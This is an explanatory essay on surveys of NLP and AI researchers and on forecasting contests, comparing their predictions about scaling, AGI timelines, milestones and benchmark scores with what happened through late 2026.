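*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results cover only people who had recently written at least two papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them (5%) completed the survey.

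The organisers advertised on the society's mailing list and on Twitter, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin and promised to donate $10 to charity for each response. Twitter brought in the most respondents, at 37%. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of the society's members. Of all respondents, 73% worked in academia.

Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be enough to practically solve any important real-world NLP problem, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Respondents chose from four levels of agreement, with no neutral option.

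The statement covers "any" important problem, so the 83% who disagreed would be right even if scaling solved 199 out of 200. A researcher who expected scaling to work nearly everywhere would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it was a dead end. The statement also covers the whole century, so nobody can tell in 2026 whether it is true.

Other answers show that many respondents did expect scaling to have limits. Half thought explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, would be necessary for some important problems. And 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would draw clearly on specific results from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This prediction can be checked in 2030 by counting the systems that do. It surprised Michael and colleagues because the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem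 to meet the condition.

The survey also shows that people can expect what they dislike. Of the respondents, 82% expected industry to produce the most widely cited papers of the next ten years, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence on the field. Similarly, 72% said the field focused too much on scale, but someone could object to that priority and still expect scaling to succeed. People who made this complaint also tended to object to the influence of private firms (a rank correlation of 0.43) and to worry about the carbon footprint of large models (0.38). These correlations are moderate, but they suggest that opinions of scaling partly reflected what respondents thought of the companies doing it.

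Agreement percentages are also easy to mistake for probabilities. In the same survey, 30% expected an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak within ten years. If those 30% gave a winter a 60% chance and everyone else gave it 5%, the average probability would be 21.5%. If all respondents gave it a 40% chance, nobody would "expect" a winter, so agreement would be zero, although the average probability would be almost twice as high. AI funding has grown a great deal since 2022, but the ten years run until 2032, and funding could still fall by half from a later peak.

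### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what share of the field would agree with each statement. Respondents picked one of five bands, such as 0–20%, and the survey team averaged the midpoints. These guesses could be scored as soon as the survey closed, unlike forecasts about technology.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted to agree |
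|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve AI's main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

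Respondents predicted that 47% would support scaling, but only 17% did, the largest gap in the survey. Sampling bias is unlikely to explain it. For true support to be 47%, about 49% of the eligible researchers who didn't take part would have had to support scaling, nearly three times the rate among those who did.

Part of the gap comes from averaging. When people are unsure what others think, their guesses spread out and the average moves towards 50%. Michael and colleagues discuss both actual and predicted agreement for twelve statements, and on those the average prediction missed by 16 points. Guessing 50% every time would have missed by 19, so respondents' knowledge of their colleagues helped only a little. They probably did better on the rest of the survey, since several of the twelve were discussed for their large gaps. Respondents were usually right about which side had the majority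 but greatly underestimated its size.

Voters seem to predict election winners well by drawing on what their friends think. NLP researchers could draw on their colleagues' views too, but many also followed the debate on Twitter, where a few enthusiasts for ever-larger models may have written much of what they read. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of scaling did not reflect the field's views.

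Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, while those who were only slightly confident missed by 18.5. Giving more weight to confident answers would have made the combined guess worse.

Opinion surveys are good at correcting researchers' mistakes about what their colleagues think. Only 11% of respondents foresaw how many of their colleagues wanted more work with other disciplines. A young researcher who wanted to do such work might have avoided it for fear that reviewers would object, when four in five colleagues were in favour. But knowing what colleagues think doesn't necessarily help researchers predict what a technology will do. The survey's 17% was a more accurate measure of opinion on scaling than the 47% respondents had guessed, but it wasn't a better forecast of how far scaling would go.

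### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) collected 475 responses for a report on the future of AI research. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. In the best-known result, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

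The 76% figure on AGI in AAAI's survey is probably a share of the respondents who answered on that subject, not of all 475. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, and about 55% chose reasoning, 36% the gap between perception and reality, and 31% robots and other AI with a physical body. AAAI's percentages for the theme of AI agents fit a group of 167 people. If between 31% and 55% answered on AGI, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people. AAAI warned that self-selection could bias the answers on some themes.

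Press reports narrowed the claim from current AI approaches to large language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 doubted that scaling up large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would lead to human-level intelligence. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI. The narrower claim follows from the original, since someone who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI must also doubt that language models will. But if AGI came from scaling up a language model combined with other existing methods, the AAAI majority would be wrong and LeCun would still be right.

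"Unlikely" also covers a wide range. A respondent who gave scaling a 40% chance of producing AGI and one who gave it 10% could both have chosen that answer. If scaling did produce AGI, the first would have a Brier score of 0.36 and the second 0.81. Combining the "unlikely" and "very unlikely" answers into one total hides more of this variation. Respondents also did not have to give a date.

### Comparing the 76% with later systems

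AI systems improved quickly after the survey. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025, the month of the AAAI report, to up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026.

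Whether this shows that the majority was wrong depends on what "current approaches" and AGI mean.

| Meaning of "current approaches" | Meaning of AGI | The majority's view in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The methods of early 2025, with more data and computing power | Any | Not refuted, because the methods also changed |
| Large neural networks, including better ways of training them | Matching specialists on long software tasks and in research mathematics | Looks wrong |
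| Large neural networks, including better ways of training them | Also learning continuously and handling the physical world as people do | Not refuted |

The first row matters because much of the improvement did not come from scale. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more to recent growth in capabilities than anything else. This supports respondents who meant that size alone wouldn't be enough, but not those who meant that researchers would need to abandon large neural networks.

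The AAAI panel's list of weaknesses is easier to check than its headline finding. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. The criticism about planning has weakened a great deal, since a model can't finish a 27-hour task without some planning. The other two were still in dispute in mid-2026. In *Transformer Founder Noam Shazeer Leaves Google for OpenAI*, the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) described an argument from Google DeepMind that today's models keep track of changing information poorly and that longer texts don't give them a stable memory.

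Some insiders have also become more doubtful. Jerry Tworek was among OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. By August 2026 he had left the company and concluded that the method had not led to AGI, according to Jiqizhixin's *After Leaving OpenAI and Google, Two Large-Model Leaders Turn to the Next Architecture* (2026). He is now promoting a new design, so he has a stake in this view.

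Another AAAI result looks weaker today. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes how, in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of computation, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs by strict logical rules. On a common-sense reading, the majority's estimate was much too high, although Lean is symbolic and nobody has said how to calculate whether it makes up 5% or 50% of a system that uses it.

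### A bet with a date

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush had a similar disagreement and bet on whether the *transformer* would still be the leading design for language models on 1 January 2027. A transformer is a neural network built around *attention*, which lets a model weigh how much each part of a text matters to every other part. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Potts (2022) listed the bet in the notes to an October 2022 podcast interview with Rush, so the bet was made then or earlier.

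Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the bet, quotes the bet's terms. Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds the state-of-the-art position in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on that date, and Rush wins if not. The bet specifies a technology, a standard and a date, as a test of endurance should. But the standard is high, since Transformers could still have a billion users and fall short of it if a rival scored better on most benchmarks.

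With under four weeks left, Frankle is almost certain to win. Huxiu reported in June 2026 that nearly all mainstream models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on transformers. In October, Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) described attention as the mechanism behind the current AI boom. Transformers had already led for several years by 2022, and a forecast made then that they would stay in the lead would have been right.

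Manifold's traders at one point gave transformers a 64% chance on the question, while 19 people who answered a similar one on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) gave them 98%. If Frankle wins, those forecasts will score 0.13 and 0.0004, but they may have been made at different times, and later forecasts are easier to make. One trader stopped betting against transformers after deciding that researchers would mostly work on better training instead of new designs. The labs did improve training, but Huxiu reports that they are also looking for new designs. In 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to lead its research on new designs.

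Rush's experience shows how hard it is to foresee this kind of endurance. He was working on machine translation when the transformer appeared, and he told Potts that its usefulness was obvious right away because it improved translation so much. But he didn't think he could have foreseen how important it would become throughout machine learning.

Even this bet's terms are unclear in places. People asked on Manifold whether it covers models that combine many smaller expert networks, or hybrids that mix attention with other mechanisms. A trader who asked Rush reported that the first kind counts as long as the experts are transformers. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a stricter rule for hybrids, requiring attention to carry most of the information passed between parts of the text. A hybrid with attention in one layer out of eight would fail that rule but might still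 count as "Transformer-like" in the bet. The bet's looser wording favours Frankle, since a successor that grew out of the transformer could count as a win for him.

Judging "most benchmarked tasks" requires a fixed list of tasks, and companies don't always disclose how their best models work. A third market, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* (SOTA means "state of the art"), has a crude rule for unclear results, which traders know before they bet. If its author finds the outcome too close to call, the answer is yes, because no rival has clearly overtaken transformers.

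*AI Perception vs. Reality*, Brooks's chapter on hype in the AAAI report, reports that 59% of the AI researchers surveyed wanted a repository of predictions about AI, regularly checked for accuracy. The figures given for "agree" and "strongly agree" add up to 69%, so one of these numbers is wrong. The 76% result couldn't go into such a repository without a date, a test for AGI and a list of the methods that count as current.

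The chapter's main finding is also ambiguous. Of those who answered, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took this to mean that people overrate AI. Most respondents probably did mean that, since they also wanted to counter hype, but someone who thought the public underrated AI would also have disagreed.

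### How authors rank their own papers

Researchers' opinions of their own papers have predicted citations fairly well. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared authors' rankings of their own 2023 submissions to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, with the citations each paper received between July 2023 and November 2024. The rankings identified well-cited papers better than reviewers' scores or the conference's decisions to accept or reject. Among papers with similar review scores, the ones their authors ranked higher also tended to receive more citations.

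Ranking probably helps because it removes the effect of general optimism. An author who thinks all five of their papers are brilliant still has to put one last. But a ranking only compares papers by the same author, so it can't show whether one author's favourite is better than another's. A developer poll could similarly ask people who know several languages well to rank them by how widely they expect others to use them.

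Authors also know things that reviewers don't, such as which results held up in later experiments. But they can influence citation counts by giving talks about their favourite paper, building on it and citing it themselves. Excluding self-citations would remove some of this effect, but not the effect of the talks. Citations over 16 months measure early attention. A paper can be widely cited in its first year because its method is fashionable, even if nobody uses that method five years later.

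## AI researchers' forecasts compared with what happened

The AAAI survey's respondents gave their views on scaling without naming a year, so nobody can score their answers. Other surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will gain a particular ability, or how likely they are to gain it by a given year. Some of those years have passed, and machines gained some of the abilities decades earlier than forecast.

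### Early polls

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% of voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined the term as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys have used the same phrase for a much harder standard, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

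### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two. In 2023 the team emailed 18,459 working addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The 2023 survey is the newest with published results, and the journal version of the paper came out in October 2025.

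*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract those who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues found little sign of a strong bias, though people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as in a sample of nonrespondents. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people. Enthusiasts therefore probably didn't dominate the sample, but most respondents had seldom considered the question in depth.

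The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average reached 50%. They averaged curves rather than dates because some people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. If three respondents in ten say "never", the average curve can't rise above 70%, and the other seven must average about 71% before the overall average reaches 50%.

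A smaller group answered a similar question about when machines could take over every occupation.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the added venues gave much the same answers as the others. A change this large suggests that at least one of the two dates was badly wrong, and that researchers had not expected language models to improve so quickly.

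### Two wordings, two dates

For each question, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to estimate how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, such as 50%, and the rest to estimate its probability within a given number of years, such as 20. For machines that can do every task, answers to the first version put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, while answers to the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

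The gap between tasks and occupations is wider still. The 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every edition, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have led people to think of practical obstacles, even though both questions asked them to ignore adoption and consider only what was feasible.

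A third approach produced a date close to the first. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or 2042. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, which would make the date earlier.

Wording can matter far more for unlikely events. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

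A framing effect shows that researchers have no settled forecast for a survey to collect, though it doesn't show which answer is more accurate. Someone could quote either 2040 or 2116 from the same survey.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The AI Impacts surveys also cover narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Levermore (2023) scored forecasts for 32 of these milestones from the 2016 survey. A milestone counts as feasible if a leading lab could achieve it within a year of trying, so he compared the probability experts had given for early 2022 with whether AI had publicly reached the milestone by February 2023.

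Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and he estimated that the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse, at about 0.27, if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been two-thirds as far away. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

The score is less impressive when compared with a simpler forecast. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored about 0.22. The experts were right about how many milestones to expect, but their opinions about which ones added almost nothing. Levermore found that shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. But shuffled forecasts are easier to beat than a flat 28%, because shuffling attaches confident numbers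 to the wrong milestones.

His table makes it possible to see where the experts went wrong:

| Chance given for early 2022 (rounded down, with a minimum of 10%) | Milestones | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

AI was ahead of the forecasts in language and code and behind them in games and robotics. The six surprises in the first row were generating video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves in a game. The four disappointments in the second row were beating the best StarCraft players from video of the screen, beating people at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry.

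These verdicts involve some judgement, and Levermore's 90% range for the number achieved was 7 to 15. Rounding the probabilities down also makes the experts' forecasts look slightly less accurate than they were.

### Forecast dates and outcomes

The table below adds milestones from the 2023 survey and what has happened since. Each 2016 forecast date is 2016 plus the median number of years in Levermore's table. Grace and colleagues charted the 2023 dates but did not list them, so the table gives ranges based on their text and the order of milestones in the chart. "Early" means AI reached the milestone before the forecast date.

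| Milestone | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | not asked | after 2047 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI, November 2026 | Over 20 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2034–2047 | Arguably 2026 | About 40 years early (2016 survey), at least 7 (2023 survey) |
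| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | by 2033 | 2025 | About 26 years early (2016), up to 8 (2023) |
| Fine-tune a language model | not asked | by 2028 | 2025 | Up to 3 years early |
| Build a website that takes payments | not asked | by 2028 | By 2026 | Up to 2 years early |
| Write readable code for simple algorithms | 2026 | by 2033 | By February 2023 | At least 3 years early (2016) |
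| Beat people at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | by 2033 | Not by February 2023 | At least 2 years late (2016) |
| Beat top StarCraft players from video of the screen | 2021 | by 2033 | Not by February 2023 | At least 1 year late (2016) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | by 2033 | Not by February 2023 | At least 1 year late (2016) |
| Install the wiring in a new house | not asked | after 2033 | Not yet due | Unknown |
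| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2047 | Not yet due | Unknown |

The largest errors are in mathematics. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an annual mathematics contest for students, in 2051. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The 2023 respondents had moved the date to 2033 at the latest, but they still thought AI would write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem.

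Some of the verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the wording. The milestone about theorems requires the system to choose what to prove as well as prove it, but OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 settled a question that people had posed. The milestone about long-standing problems requires an AI to work without further human input, so a proof that needed human steering would not count. Even on a strict reading, the 2023 survey would have to be far off, since its forecast leaves more than twenty years for systems to stop needing the remaining human help.

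The evidence for coding is more indirect. The payment website counts as achieved because of METR's results on long software tasks. The fine-tuning entry relies on RE-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning work that includes fine-tuning an older language model. AI passed the human expert average on RE-Bench in 2025.

The table is also lopsided because, as of December 2026, a forecast for 2047 can have proved too late but not too early. Scoring the 2023 survey now will therefore turn up mostly early arrivals, even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The 2016 survey is a fairer test, because respondents gave 28 of its 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. The other four were the two in mathematics, writing a bestselling novel, and translating a newly discovered language. AI has reached one of the mathematics milestones, and arguably both, decades early.

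*Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, gives 2034 as the forecast date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Levermore's median for the same milestone is 2046 because he used only one of the two wordings. It is hard to test whether an AI-written novel "could" reach the list unless a publisher sells one.

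Researchers may also not know what AI can already do outside their own area. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* noticed that respondents in 2022 still put several milestones about five years away. ChatGPT met some of these within months, and at least one had seemingly been met before the survey began. The method partly explains this, because AI Impacts kept old milestones on the list and its curves start at the survey date, so every milestone gets a future date. But respondents could have answered "one year", and many evidently didn't.

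### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of benchmark results are easier to score than forecasts of milestones because the result is a number. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organized one of the first contests for such forecasts. It offered cash prizes for accurately predicting the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. The participants were mostly experienced forecasters, not AI researchers.

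Forecasters badly underestimated scores on two tests that language models take, but came within a few points on two that involve images. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, they expected about 13% and the best model scored about 50%, a level they hadn't expected until 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. On a test of recognising actions in video, they expected 73% and the result was 75%. On a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering, they expected 70% and the result was 67%.

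The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, collected forecasts from specialists and superforecasters. Grace and colleagues report that its 88 superforecasters gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, against 3% from its AI experts. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included questions that could be answered by 2025.

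AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, in July 2025, but AI experts had expected this around 2030 and superforecasters around 2035. Across these four questions, AI experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%.

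The AI experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects in the tournament. The superforecasters' caution probably made them more accurate on questions where little changes and less accurate on questions about a technology that was changing quickly.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast what would happen by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the 421 entries. Most participants came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half the participants expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the AI Impacts respondents.

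| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
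| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast beat a persistence forecast on all five benchmarks. Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing software, was too high. Participants who commented on that benchmark had pointed out that labs trained hard for it and that scores usually rise quickly once they start improving. Epoch AI thought these arguments were reasonable and couldn't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%.

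The starting values include results from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Some participants answered before that announcement and some after, so the median combines forecasts made with different information.

The median forecast for public concern missed by 1.4 percentage points, while assuming no change would have missed by about 0.2. Some participants thought that worries about jobs and safety would make technology a leading political issue, but it stayed a minor one.

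Participants expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, and it grew about 6.5 times. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, the high end of the growth participants mentioned, gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity, to which the median forecast had given a 60% probability, for model autonomy (65%), and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (30%). The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. Participants had mostly doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with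 a biological weapon.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. It also says that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts suggest machines are on track to reach human level around 2030. That inference is weak because, by the project's own results, both groups forecast the benchmarks about equally well, so the benchmarks can't show which group is right about 2030. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the tests measure what matters in most jobs.

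### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer new questions roughly every month and explain their reasoning. Because the same people answer repeatedly and most answers can be checked against outcomes, the panel should eventually show who forecasts well, as the scored polls in IARPA's tournament did.

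The fourth set, in November and December 2025, included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast that the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030.

This test was very small, as a reader pointed out beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's post. It had 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, so luck could explain much of the forecasting error. The top scorer among many models also tends to score above its true ability, because luck helps determine which model comes first. Forecasters could have allowed for this, since the question asked for the best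 score.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth set of forecasts, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR's measure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

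The experts' median forecast is about what a doubling every seven months would give, which was the pace METR estimated in early 2025. By November 2026 METR was reporting a doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% measure has followed that pace since May, it will be near 14 hours at the end of December, about four times the forecast. This is only a rough guide, because METR's newer estimate is for tasks that models complete half the time and uses a revised set of tasks. But the experts seem to have extended an old trend after the pace had changed.

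Panellists have also raised their expectations. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's ratings hardly changed. Forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A single rise proves little, but several more in a row would suggest that the panel reacts too slowly to news.

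Some of the panel's long-range forecasts came true quickly. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports wide disagreement among the experts, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved with AI fourteen years before the deadline. The median forecast therefore had a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.04 or less for the top quarter and 0.49 or more for the bottom quarter.

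Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath (solve nearly all of it) by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025.

### What the 23% meant

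The panel's experts read three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The experts then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match to the actual state of AI. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The 23% became the panel's best-known early result, described as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, although the question hadn't asked for a chance.

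This is a peer prediction question, like the NLP survey's questions about colleagues' views. The institute first reported the two figures as the chances of each scenario. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability, as two invented panellists show:

- Ana thinks there is a 23% chance of a dramatic leap, after which everyone would choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody would.
- Ben is certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens.

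Ana and Ben would both answer 23%, if Ana reports the average share she expects. Yet Ana gives a 23% chance that a majority will choose "rapid", and Ben gives a 0% chance. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel will choose it. The upper limit applies when there is a 46% chance that exactly half choose "rapid" and otherwise nobody does.

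Critics also objected that panellists had to pick the closest of three scenarios. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described still had to choose "slow", and "rapid" could be the closest match without all of its claims coming true. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. One critic thought this was far too much progress for the lowest option. One of the report's authors replied that other people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Going by METR's results, the coding part of "slow" has probably arrived four years early.

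The author defended the method, saying it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. But by early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The question about AGI in the eighth set avoids the confusion. Experts estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and separately the year this will happen if it does. AGI here means AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability, with 2050 as the median year if it happens.

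"AGI by 2050" therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. To reach an overall probability of 50%, the forecast has to include 62.5% of the cases in which AGI arrives, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. The experts put three-quarters of those cases before 2065, so the overall even chance falls at about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. (Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, so this date is approximate.)

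### Expertise, subject and time

Knowing more about AI seems to have helped a little. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the benchmark results that actually occurred, and members of the public have generally expected less progress than either group. But the kind of expertise made almost no difference on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Of 408 comparisons between groups such as economists and computer scientists, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would be expected to by chance. The median forecasts of economists and industry staff were similar, even though economists are supposed to be sceptics and industry staff enthusiasts.

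Experts can also share a mistake. AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, much as the wind specialists had underestimated how far costs would fall.

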